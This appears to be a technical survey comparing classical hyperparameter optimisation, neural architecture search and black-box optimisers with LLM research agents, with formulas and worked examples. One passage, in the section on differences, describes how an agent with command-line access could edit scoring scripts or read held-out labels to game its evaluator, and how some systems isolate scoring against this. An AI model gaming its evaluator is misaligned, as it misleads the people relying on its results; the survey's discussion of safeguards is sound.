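# Classical AutoML, Neural Architecture Search and Black-Box Optimisation Compared with LLM-Driven Research

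## Research as a search for the best-scoring candidate

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses software to make choices that a person would otherwise make when building a machine learning system, such as how to clean the data, which learning algorithm to use and how to configure it. Two of its branches have large literatures. Hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) searches over the settings of a learning algorithm that training does not fit, such as the size of each training step. Neural architecture search (NAS) searches over a neural network's layers and the connections between them. HPO is a case of black-box optimisation, and NAS often is too, because each looks for the best input to a function that one can evaluate at chosen points but cannot inspect or differentiate.

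In the past few years, systems built on large language models (LLMs) have taken up the same work. An LLM research agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. It works with text and code, whereas a classical optimiser works with numbers, but both follow the same search outline. A proposer picks a candidate, which may be a setting of hyperparameters, an architecture or a whole training program. An evaluation gives the candidate a numerical score, called the objective. The search keeps the best candidate so far, called the incumbent, and stops when it has used up its budget of time, compute or trials. This similarity raises the question of which lessons from decades of AutoML apply to LLM agents.

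### Training, validation and test data

What the objective measures depends on how the person running the search divides the data. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, for example, Li (2026) set two LLM agents to build a model that labels dashcam videos as showing a collision or not. The dataset holds 1,500 videos, half of them with a collision or a near miss, and Li divided it by video into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data.

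The learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the model, until the errors on the 1,200 training videos are small. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these parameters, which the learning algorithm outputs, from hyperparameters, which it takes as input. A model's low error on the training videos is weak evidence that it will do well on new videos, because a flexible model can also fit chance patterns in the training data, which is called overfitting. The search therefore compares candidates by their scores on the 150 validation videos, which were not used to fit the parameters.

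Once the search has picked the candidate with the best validation score, that score is no longer neutral evidence either, because luck may have helped the candidate win. The 150 test videos are therefore kept out of the search and used to measure its result. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) followed this rule strictly. It set aside a random 30% of any dataset that came without a ready-made split, and it used test data only once, after the search had finished.

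Every video in the validation set is one fewer to train on, but a small validation set gives a noisy score. An accuracy of 90% on 150 videos has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than many of the improvements a search will find. Bischl and colleagues give training on two thirds of the data as a common rule of thumb for a single split. The usual alternative is k-fold cross-validation, which cuts the data into k parts, trains k times with a different part left out each time, and averages the k scores on the left-out parts. This uses the data better and lowers the noise, though by less than k independent measurements would, because the training sets overlap.

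### Hyperparameter optimisation as a formula

What the person running the search wants is low error on new data. Formally, the generalisation error of a learning algorithm with a given setting is

$$\mathrm{GE}(\mathcal{I},\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,L\big(y,\ \mathcal{I}_{\lambda}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the learning algorithm, $\lambda$ is its hyperparameter setting and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ is the training set, so $\mathcal{I}_{\lambda}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ is the trained model. The pair $(x,y)$ is a new example with its true label, such as a video and whether it shows a collision. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's prediction for $x$ is from $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the training sets and new examples that the same source could produce.

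Nobody can compute that average from a finite dataset, so HPO puts an estimate in its place. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, state the problem as

$$\lambda^{*}\in\arg\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \widehat{\mathrm{GE}}(\mathcal{I},\lambda,\mathcal{J},L).$$

The search space $\Lambda$ contains every setting the search may try. In Li's study it included learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ and batch sizes of 16, 32, 64 or 128. $\mathcal{J}$ is the list of data splits, either a single split or the k splits of cross-validation. The hat marks an estimate. Much of the difficulty in HPO comes from relying on this estimate, because $\lambda^{*}$, the setting with the lowest estimated error, may not have the lowest true error.

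The loss used in training may also differ from the score used in the search. Bischl and colleagues call these the inner and outer loss. Training usually needs a differentiable function that is quick to compute, while the search can use any measure that suits the task. Li's best models trained on focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, but the search ranked them by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks collisions above everything else.

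HPO minimises a function that has no formula to differentiate. Each evaluation requires training a model, which may take hours, and repeating it with another random split gives a different score. Every HPO method therefore runs the same loop: propose a setting, evaluate it, add the setting and its score to an archive, and use the archive to propose again. The incumbent after $t$ trials is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Schneider and colleagues call it overtuning when a search ends with an incumbent that generalises worse than an earlier one.

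### Choosing the algorithm and the architecture too

HPO in this form takes the learning algorithm as given. That leaves out a choice that can matter a great deal. Thornton and colleagues ran 39 classification algorithms from WEKA, an open-source machine learning package, with their default settings. On one dataset the best of them misclassified 5% of the test examples and the worst 99%. They proposed to search over algorithms and settings together, and named this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem (CASH). In the notation above, with algorithms $\mathcal{I}^{(1)},\dots,\mathcal{I}^{(m)}$ that each have their own search space $\Lambda^{(j)}$, it reads

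$$(j^{*},\lambda^{*})\in\arg\min_{j,\ \lambda\in\Lambda^{(j)}}\ \widehat{\mathrm{GE}}(\mathcal{I}^{(j)},\lambda,\mathcal{J},L).$$

Thornton and colleagues turned CASH back into HPO by treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter. This choice sits at the root of a tree, and the other hyperparameters are active only when the root selects the algorithm they belong to. Their tool, Auto-WEKA, had 786 hyperparameters arranged this way. Even with at most ten values for each, the space would hold more than $10^{47}$ settings. On 20 of 21 datasets, Auto-WEKA still reached a lower cross-validation error than a random search given more than three times the computing time. Its advantage was smaller on test data, where it beat both the random search and the best default algorithm on 15 of the 21 datasets.

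NAS extends the search to the network itself. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define the goal as finding, within a fixed budget, the architecture with the highest validation accuracy for a given dataset and training pipeline. A common formal version has two levels:

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^{*}(a),a)\quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(a)=\arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,a).$$

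The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^{*}(a)$ with the lowest training loss for an architecture $a$. The outer problem is to find the architecture in the search space $\mathcal{A}$ that has the lowest validation loss after training. Some researchers treat this as HPO restricted to the hyperparameters that describe the architecture, but the search spaces look different in practice. Most hyperparameters have ranges that do not depend on each other, whereas an architecture is a graph in which one choice determines the options for the next. NAS-Bench-101, a small space built for benchmarking, has 423,624 architectures, and the widely used DARTS space has about $10^{18}$.

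*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides any NAS method into three parts. The search space fixes which architectures the method can represent. The search strategy, the proposer, determines which one to try next. Performance estimation assigns the score. The simplest estimate comes from training each architecture fully and validating it, but this takes a lot of computation. An influential 2017 search by Zoph and Le used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, and later researchers put much work into finding estimates that need less computation. The division does not fit every method. In what White and colleagues call one-shot methods, candidate architectures share the weights of one large network, and the method trains the network and selects the architecture in a single process, so search strategy and performance estimation cannot be separated.

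### The general problem

The candidate in this loop does not have to be a model. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017), a paper on Google's internal tuning service, treats a complex system as a black box once it becomes "easier to experiment with than to understand". This definition covers a chemical process or a database server as well as a neural network. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines the general problem as finding a candidate that maximises $f(c)$ over a search space $\mathcal{C}$, where the optimiser learns about $f$ only by submitting candidates. Before round $t$, the optimiser has a history $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ of all earlier candidates and their scores. It chooses $c_t$, receives $f(c_t)$, adds both to the history and repeats until the budget runs out. The paper's list of possible candidates includes molecules, biological sequences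 and executable programs.

Once the candidates include programs, using an LLM research agent is a small extension of the same search. Li describes an agent as a search policy $\pi(c_t\mid\mathcal{H}_{t-1})$, a partly random rule that takes the history of experiments and returns the next configuration. In the dashcam study, the agents received the history as text, with a leaderboard, a summary of recent configurations and the logs of crashed runs. They replied with a structured configuration file, and the system trained the model and recorded its validation score. The loop completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days. An ordinary HPO tool could have replaced the agents without changing the problem.

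Many agents have more freedom than that, and for them Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, gives a broader description. The unit of search is a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of one run: what the agent read, what code it wrote, which experiments it ran and what came back. A trajectory has a cost $\kappa(\tau)$ and ends in an artifact $r(\tau)$, which may be a program, a training method or a paper. An evaluator $e$ scores the trajectory, and where it returns several scores a function $\omega$ combines them into one number. For a given task, the system approximately solves

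$$\tau^{*}\approx\arg\max_{\tau:\ \kappa(\tau)\le B}\ \omega(e(\tau)),$$

where $\tau$ ranges over the trajectories that the system can produce within its budget $B$. It then returns the artifact $r(\tau^{*})$. The sign is only approximate because no system can try every trajectory; each samples some and keeps the best.

Akhbari sets the evaluator against a second function, the true quality $q$ of the artifact, and calls the distance between them the proxy–quality gap:

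$$\Delta(\tau)=\big|\,\omega(e(\tau))-\omega(q(r(\tau)))\,\big|.$$

The search raises $e$ and never observes $q$. The same is true of HPO, where $e$ corresponds to the validation score and $q$ to the generalisation error.

| Part of the search | Hyperparameter optimisation | Neural architecture search | LLM research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A setting, sometimes with a choice of algorithm | A network architecture | A training program, an algorithm or a paper with its code |
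| Search space | Ranges that a person writes down | Graphs that a person's rules permit | Whatever the agent can write with its tools |
| Proposer | Random search, evolution, Bayesian optimisation | The same, plus reinforcement learning and gradient methods | A language model with tools and memory |
| Objective | Estimated generalisation error | Validation loss or accuracy | Evaluator's score, from data, a simulator or a language-model judge |
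| History | Settings and scores | Architectures and scores | Scores, code, logs and notes |
| Usual budget | Trials or hours | Processor time | Processor time, evaluator calls, tokens or dollars |
| What the score stands in for | Error on new data | Error on new data | Quality of the research |

### Three differences

The table makes the two kinds of search look more alike than some practitioners think they are. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher behind autoresearch, a loop in which an LLM agent runs machine learning experiments, called the NAS of earlier years "totally useless by comparison" because an LLM writes arbitrary code (Fortune, 2026). This is a developer's opinion of his own project, not a measurement, but it points to a real difference. An LLM's search space can be any program, whereas a classical search cannot leave the space its designer wrote down. Elsken and colleagues had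 already noted that a designer's knowledge makes the space smaller and easier to search but may also exclude architectures that nobody has thought of.

The person who sets up the search decides how much freedom the system has. Li's agents chose from 108,000 combinations of discrete options. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, edits only the regions of code that its user marks. Random search, which Bischl and colleagues call a surprisingly strong baseline for HPO, needs a distribution to sample from, and there is no obvious one over all training programs. Whoever runs an open-ended agent therefore loses the simplest check on whether its choices are better than chance.

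The second difference is that the proposer brings prior knowledge. In classical HPO, that knowledge comes from the designer, who sets the ranges and decides, for example, to search a penalty term on a logarithmic scale. An LLM has read about architectures and loss functions in training, and it can also read error messages and trace which idea came from which. Li argues that it therefore searches with strictly more information than a Bayesian optimiser working on numbers. As evidence, Li reports that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. This shows that architecture mattered on this task, but not that the agents' knowledge led them to the right one.

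Chen and colleagues tested the point more directly by changing what an agent knows while keeping the problem the same. On six practical tasks in tuning and chip design, the agent's mean score was 0.465 (higher is better) when the names of the task and its variables were hidden, and 0.595 when they were restored. Adding further domain advice lowered the score to 0.569, because the advice helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They then built artificial problems in which only four of twelve variables mattered. Correct information about which four, together with a description of the function's shape near the optimum, raised the mean score from 0.685 to 0.872; with the wrong four, the score was 0.682. So prior knowledge can help a lot if it is correct. However, several of the practical tasks come from established public benchmarks, so restoring the names may have helped because the model understands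 what the variables mean or because it remembers values that worked for others.

The third difference is that the agent may be able to reach the evaluator. A Bayesian optimiser only sends a list of numbers to the scoring code and gets a score back. An agent with a command line can open, run and edit files, and unless someone prevents it, these may include the scoring script or the held-out labels. Akhbari therefore counts the evaluator as a component of the research system and regards it as the one most exposed to gaming. Existing systems differ widely in how they handle scoring. AIRA₂, an agent for machine learning benchmarks, scores every candidate in a separate container on data that the agent never reads, and keeps a further part of the data hidden from the search until the run ends. (Its designers call this last part validation data, although it serves as a test set.) ml-intern, an open-source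 agent from Hugging Face, has no separate scoring stage, and the agent interprets its own results.

### What the framework leaves out

Treating research as maximisation assumes that somebody has already chosen the question. Akhbari compared ten recent systems, including AlphaEvolve and AIRA₂, and found that each works on a fixed set of tasks and none generates its own problems. There are precedents for generating problems, such as POET, a system from before the era of LLMs that evolved new environments alongside the agents that had to cope with them. But for the current systems, a person decides that collisions in dashcam videos are worth detecting and that average precision is the right measure of success. Where quality has several dimensions, such as correctness, novelty and cost, a person also decides how much of one is worth giving up for another, a decision that is implicit in the formula's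 $\omega$.

The parallel between validation scores and research scores also fails when the artifact is a paper. Nobody can compute a model's generalisation error exactly, but a fresh test set estimates it without bias, which shows how far off the validation score was. An LLM agent can use the same check when its artifact is a trained model, but there is no comparable way to sample a paper's true quality. Akhbari therefore treats $q$ as a target for designers, since in general nobody can measure it.

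Novelty is even harder to measure. Critics often complain that automated research systems lack taste, which Akhbari says can mean either that a system proposes few new ideas or that its evaluator ranks ideas badly. The proxy–quality gap at least defines the second failure, but Akhbari offers no measure of the first. As a result, an agent that rediscovers a known trick gets the same credit as one that invents a new trick if their scores are equal.

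The objective also does not reward understanding. Li says many of the dashcam experiments were useful for learning how different designs behave, even though they did not improve on the best score. Under the formula, such an experiment is wasted budget unless it leads to a better candidate before the budget runs out.

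## How classical optimisers choose the next trial

A bad score can still help a search if the optimiser uses it to choose a better candidate later. Classical optimisers differ mainly in how they use earlier scores. Random search doesn't use them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to them and uses the model to choose the next candidate. Evolutionary methods generate new candidates from earlier ones that scored better.

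### Random search

People often tune hyperparameters with grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. Four values for each of seven hyperparameters require 16,384 trials. Random search instead draws each trial independently from a distribution over the search space and keeps the best. For a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the distribution is usually uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1.

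Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain why random search beats a grid when only a few hyperparameters matter. Suppose the score depends strongly on the learning rate and hardly at all on a second hyperparameter. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine trials, whereas nine random trials test nine. The researcher doesn't need to know which hyperparameter matters, because random trials test many different values of each one.

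Their experiments suggest that this situation is common. They tuned seven hyperparameters of a small neural network on eight image datasets, and only one to four of the seven had much effect on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but which others mattered varied by dataset, so no single small grid would have suited all eight. The best of 8 random trials matched or beat an earlier study's grid searches, which had averaged 100 trials.

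The chance of success is easy to calculate. If a fraction $v$ of the search space is good enough, $T$ random trials find at least one good setting with probability

$$1-(1-v)^{T}.$$

For $v=5\%$, 59 trials give a 95% chance. The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, but it often affects $v$. For $v=0.1\%$, the same chance takes about 3,000 trials. Bergstra and Bengio had this problem with deep belief networks, an older kind of neural network with up to 32 hyperparameters in their setup. Compared with an expert's mixture of manual and grid search, 128 random trials did worse on three of the eight datasets, about as well on four and better on one. The expert needed only 41 trials on average and used each result to decide what to try next.

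### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation automates that use of earlier results. After a few random trials, it fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the score of any setting from the trials so far. A formula called the acquisition function then rates how useful each setting would be to try. The optimiser runs the highest-rated setting, adds the score to its record, refits the surrogate and repeats.

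The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried setting a normal distribution of possible scores. It rests on a kernel $k(\lambda,\lambda')$, a function that states how closely the scores of two settings should agree, usually because the settings lie close together. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the scores of the settings tried so far, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between those settings, $\mathbf{k}(\lambda)$ the vector of kernel values between them and a new setting $\lambda$, and $m$ the score expected before any trial. The prediction for $\lambda$ then has mean and variance

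$$\mu(\lambda)=m+\mathbf{k}(\lambda)^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m),\qquad \sigma^{2}(\lambda)=k(\lambda,\lambda)-\mathbf{k}(\lambda)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(\lambda).$$

Near a tried setting, the mean is close to the observed score and the variance is small. Far from all of them, the mean returns to $m$ and the variance to its starting value. (If repeated trials of one setting give different scores, the noise variance goes on the diagonal of $K$.)

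The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. With $y^{*}$ as the incumbent's error, it is the average amount by which a trial would lower the best error, counting any result worse than $y^{*}$ as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda)=\int_{-\infty}^{y^{*}}(y^{*}-y)\,p(y\mid\lambda)\,dy.$$

For a normal prediction the integral works out to

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda)=(y^{*}-\mu)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{y^{*}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

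where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. Expected improvement rises when the predicted error falls and also when the uncertainty grows. It therefore balances exploitation, which means searching near good results, against exploration, which means searching where little is known.

### A choice between two learning rates

Suppose a search has run one trial, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a validation error of 20%. Before that trial, the surrogate predicted an error of 25% at every learning rate, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Its kernel is $25\,e^{-d^{2}/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two learning rates in powers of ten. The optimiser must choose between 0.002, close to the first trial, and 0.01, one power of ten away.

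| | Learning rate 0.002 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ from 0.001 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Predicted error $\mu$ | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | 1.47 points | 3.98 points |
| $z$ | −0.15 | −0.49 |
| Probability of beating 20% | 44% | 31% |
| Expected improvement | 0.48 points | 0.79 points |

Expected improvement selects 0.01 because its gain over the incumbent could be much larger, even though it has a higher predicted error than 0.002 and is less likely to beat the incumbent. Probability of improvement, another acquisition function, measures only the chance of beating the incumbent, so it would select 0.002.

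Now suppose the trial at 0.01 gives an error of 26%. The incumbent stays the same, but the surrogate now predicts that error rises with the learning rate. Before this trial, the expected improvement was 0.48 points at both 0.0005 and 0.002, which are equally far from 0.001 on a log scale. It now rises to 0.91 points at 0.0005 and falls to less than 0.01 at 0.002, so the search moves towards lower learning rates.

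A Gaussian process optimiser inverts a matrix to propose each trial, and the time this takes grows as the cube of the number of trials so far. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues needed about 150 seconds per proposal after 200 trials, which is little if each trial takes hours. They also had to search for the maximum of expected improvement, which tends to have many peaks. In a test with ten hyperparameters, they ran 30 random trials and then compared the Gaussian process with further random search. Over 20 repetitions, the Gaussian process found noticeably better settings.

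### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

A Gaussian process predicts the score from the setting. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in the same paper, works the other way round and models which settings tend to go with good scores. Each proposal takes four steps:

1. Sort the past trials by error and put the best fraction $\gamma$ in a good group and the rest in a bad group. With $\gamma=0.15$ and 20 trials, the good group has three members.
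2. Estimate a probability density $\ell(\lambda)$ from the settings in the good group and another, $g(\lambda)$, from the bad group. Each density is an average of small bumps, one centred on each trial, and a broad one that covers the whole range.
3. Draw a batch of candidates from $\ell$, for example 100.
4. Run the candidate with the highest ratio $\ell(\lambda)/g(\lambda)$.

The ratio comes from expected improvement. Let $y^{*}$ now be the error that separates the two groups. If settings in the good group follow the density $\ell$ whatever their exact score, then Bayes' rule gives

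$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda)=\frac{\ell(\lambda)}{\gamma\,\ell(\lambda)+(1-\gamma)\,g(\lambda)}\int_{-\infty}^{y^{*}}(y^{*}-y)\,p(y)\,dy\ \propto\ \left(\gamma+(1-\gamma)\frac{g(\lambda)}{\ell(\lambda)}\right)^{-1}.$$

The integral is the same for every $\lambda$, so the candidate with the highest $\ell/g$ also has the highest expected improvement. The integral is also the only part that measures the size of an improvement, so expected improvement ranks candidates in the same order as probability of improvement, as Watanabe (2023) points out in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*. TPE therefore favours candidates that are likely to join the good group, however small the gain, and so tends to search locally.

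According to Watanabe, a smaller $\gamma$, and so a smaller good group, leads to more exploration. With few good trials, the peaks of $\ell$ are narrow, so a few bad results nearby can cancel them, which gives the broad bump more weight. On one test function, TPE needed around 500 evaluations to find the best region with a constant $\gamma$, and around 100 when $\gamma$ shrank with the square root of the number of trials.

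The "tree-structured" in TPE's name refers to search spaces, like Auto-WEKA's, in which some hyperparameters depend on others. For example, a network has a dropout rate for its third layer (the share of that layer's units switched off at random in training) only if it has a third layer. TPE can estimate the density of that rate from the trials in which it existed. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, lists this as one of TPE's advantages, along with its simplicity and the ease of running trials in parallel. TPE is also fast. After 200 trials, Bergstra and colleagues needed about 10 seconds per proposal with TPE, compared with 150 for their Gaussian process.

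### SMAC and random forests

Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown published SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration) in 2011. It keeps the loop of Bayesian optimisation but replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a set of decision trees each fitted to a different random sample of the past trials. Each tree splits the search space into regions using tests such as whether the learning rate is below 0.01. It predicts a new trial's score by averaging the scores of the sampled trials in the same region.

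The trees' predictions differ because the trees were trained on different samples, and SMAC uses this spread to measure uncertainty. Suppose four trees predict errors of 19%, 20%, 22% and 23% for a new setting. The mean is 21% and the standard deviation is about 1.6 points. If the incumbent has an error of 20%, the formula for expected improvement gives 0.25 points.

Trees can split on a category as easily as on a number, so they suit large mixed spaces such as Auto-WEKA's, but they extrapolate badly. Far from any trial, all the trees may repeat their predictions for the nearest region with data, so the forest's estimated uncertainty can be low where it has no data. SMAC reduces this problem by also running some randomly chosen settings.

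### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) does not predict scores at all. It keeps a normal distribution over the search space and moves it towards good settings. In each generation it samples a batch of $K$ settings,

$$\lambda_{k}=\mathbf{m}+\sigma\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},C),\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

where the mean $\mathbf{m}$ is the centre of the search, the step size $\sigma$ is its overall width and the covariance matrix $C$ is its shape. (Here $\sigma$ describes how widely the search samples, not how uncertain a prediction is.) Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes how each of the three changes once the batch has scores.

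The mean moves to a weighted average of the best settings in the batch, often the better half, with more weight on those that rank higher. The covariance matrix then changes so that successful steps become more likely. With $\mathbf{y}_{i}=(\lambda_{(i)}-\mathbf{m})/\sigma$ as the step from the old mean to the $i$-th best setting, a simplified form of the update is

$$C\leftarrow(1-c_{1}-c_{\mu})\,C+c_{1}\,\mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^{\top}+c_{\mu}\sum_{i}w_{i}\,\mathbf{y}_{i}\mathbf{y}_{i}^{\top}.$$

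The weights $w_{i}$ add up to one, and $c_{1}$ and $c_{\mu}$ are small learning rates. The evolution path $\mathbf{p}$ is a sum of the mean's recent moves in which older moves count less. If good results require raising the learning rate and the batch size together, successful steps will point in that diagonal direction, and the update stretches the distribution along it.

The step size $\sigma$ depends on the length of a similar path. If recent moves point the same way, their sum is longer than the sum of random moves would be. The search could have covered the distance in fewer, longer steps, so $\sigma$ grows. If the moves cancel out, the search is stepping back and forth across a good region, so $\sigma$ shrinks.

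CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so replacing every error by its logarithm would change nothing. This also makes crashed runs easy to handle, since any sufficiently bad score ranks them last. CMA-ES is designed for continuous numbers, however, so unordered choices such as the type of optimiser need extra handling. It may also need many trials. Hansen recommends learning rates for the covariance matrix $C$ that shrink roughly as the inverse square of the number of hyperparameters, so a search over many of them may use up its budget before $C$ has adapted much.

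### Architecture search by reinforcement learning

In NAS, candidate networks vary in size, so they do not fit easily into a fixed-length list of numbers. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) instead represented an architecture as a sequence of choices. Its proposer, called the controller, was a small neural network. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters, each from four options, as well as which earlier layers to take input from. It drew each choice at random, with probabilities that depended on the choices before it.

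A computer then built and trained the network, and its validation accuracy determined the controller's reward $R$. The controller learned by REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning rule. For a batch of $n$ architectures, each a sequence of choices $a_{1},\dots,a_{T}$, the rule changes the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P\big(a_{t}^{(k)}\mid a_{1}^{(k)},\dots,a_{t-1}^{(k)};\theta\big)\,(R_{k}-b),$$

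where $b$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. Choices in architectures that did better than this average become more likely, and choices in those that did worse become less likely.

The search trained 12,800 architectures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks according to White and colleagues, or three to four weeks according to Elsken and colleagues. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images. The best published human-designed network of a similar kind had an error rate of 3.74%, though one with an extra technique had reached 3.46%. The result also depended partly on manual work, because Zoph and Le tuned the best architecture's training settings with a grid search and added 40 filters to every layer. On a language task, the controller's best architectures were clearly better than those found by random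 search.

### Architecture search by ageing evolution

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) showed that a much simpler proposer could do as well. The method first trains and scores a population of 100 random architectures. In each cycle, it draws 25 members of the population at random and copies the most accurate. It makes one random change to the copy, such as replacing an operation or rerouting a connection, then trains the result and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest member, regardless of accuracy. At the end, it returns the best architecture found at any point in the search.

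Earlier evolutionary methods usually removed a poor member instead of the oldest. Real and colleagues suggest that ageing works better because training is noisy. An architecture that once scored well by luck could otherwise stay in the population for the whole search and produce many descendants. With ageing, an architecture survives only if its copies also score well when trained again. This explanation is partly speculative, but ageing also helped in an artificial search space they built to have noise as its only difficulty.

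"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times with the same search space and training code. Each run covered 20,000 architectures and took about seven days on 450 GPUs, or nearly four GPU-hours per architecture. Evolution improved fastest at first. By the end, evolution and reinforcement learning had reached similar accuracy, ahead of random search, but the evolved networks needed less computation. The test was fairer than most because the team first tuned both methods, trying five configurations for evolution and eight learning rates for reinforcement learning.

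Few groups had the resources to run searches of this size, and the field has since moved on from them. Weight sharing later reduced the compute needed to score candidates, as did methods such as Hyperband, which stops weak candidates early.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

With so many methods available, it is natural to ask which is best. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that the question has no answer if every possible objective counts equally. Let the search space $\Lambda$ and the set of possible scores $Y$ both be finite, and consider only optimisers that never try the same candidate twice. Then for any two optimisers $A$ and $B$, any number of trials $t$ and any sequence of scores $(y_{1},\dots,y_{t})$,

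$$\sum_{f}P(y_{1},\dots,y_{t}\mid f,A)=\sum_{f}P(y_{1},\dots,y_{t}\mid f,B),$$

where the sum runs over all $|Y|^{|\Lambda|}$ functions $f$ from $\Lambda$ to $Y$. Any measure of success that depends only on the observed scores, such as the best score after 50 trials, therefore has the same average for every optimiser. Bayesian optimisation does no better on this average than random search, or than an optimiser that deliberately moves towards bad scores.

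When all functions are equally likely, earlier scores carry no information about untried candidates. For example, with three learning rates that can each be good or bad, there are eight possible functions. If the first trial is good, four functions remain, and the second learning rate is good in exactly two of them. The same is true if the first trial is bad.

Real objectives are not drawn evenly from the set of all functions. Most functions in that set are tables of unrelated numbers, in which a learning rate of 0.0010 might be excellent and 0.0011 useless. In real training, similar settings usually give similar scores, and often only a few hyperparameters matter much. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that the equality holds for a set of functions exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. A set of smooth functions fails that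 condition because shuffling destroys the smoothness. An optimiser can then do better by making correct assumptions about the objective, and it will do worse where those assumptions are wrong.

The differences can be large in practice. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 hyperparameters of the small language model in Karpathy's autoresearch. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time, in three separate runs. The score was the number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of validation text, so lower is better.

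| Method | Mean best score | Standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |

The starting configuration scored about 0.991, so random search achieved less than a third of TPE's improvement. With three runs per method, the differences between TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES are too small to rank them. CMA-ES produced the best single run of the three, at 0.9741, but also a mediocre one at 0.9829. All three clearly beat random search, partly because they learned from crashes, while random search kept proposing models too large for the GPU's memory. Those runs failed quickly, however, which left time for more trials.

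### What these methods have in common

All of these searches keep an explicit record of past trials, but they use different amounts of it. Random search uses it only to pick the best trial. A Gaussian process uses every setting and score for each proposal, while CMA-ES condenses them into a mean, a step size, a covariance matrix and the evolution paths. Zoph and Le's controller is the least transparent, because what it has learned is spread over the weights of a neural network. Even so, a program updates these weights by a fixed rule after each batch of results, so no result is accidentally left out.

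Classical optimisers control exploration just as explicitly, through quantities such as the $\sigma$ term in expected improvement, the fraction $\gamma$ in TPE or the number of architectures that compete to become a parent in ageing evolution. If a search settles too early, a researcher can look up the responsible quantity and change it. Even though some choices are random, anyone with the code, the random seed and the scores can work out why the optimiser proposed a particular candidate.

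None of these methods uses the meaning of a setting. If someone renamed the learning rate "x7" and kept its range and scale, every method here would make the same proposals. By contrast, the LLM agent that Chen and colleagues tested did worse when they hid the names. Human knowledge enters the classical methods only through the ranges and scales that the designer sets and through assumptions such as the kernel. In the autoresearch experiment, anyone who trains networks would have expected a deeper model with a larger batch to need more memory. TPE and CMA-ES could infer this only from failed runs, which Ferreira and colleagues recorded with a penalty score of 100.

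## How LLM research agents choose the next experiment

A language model brings knowledge of neural networks to a search, but it has no built-in rule, like expected improvement, for using earlier scores to choose the next trial. Designers of research agents therefore put the model inside a search program. Each new experiment requires choosing an earlier program to start from and deciding what to change in it. The language model always decides what to change. The designs differ mainly in how they choose the starting program and how much of the history they show the model.

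### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch always starts from the incumbent. Its repository has three main files. `prepare.py` contains the data, the evaluation code and the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model reads. `train.py` contains the model and its training loop. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. The agent may change anything in `train.py` but may not edit `prepare.py`. The objective is validation bits per byte, which does not depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

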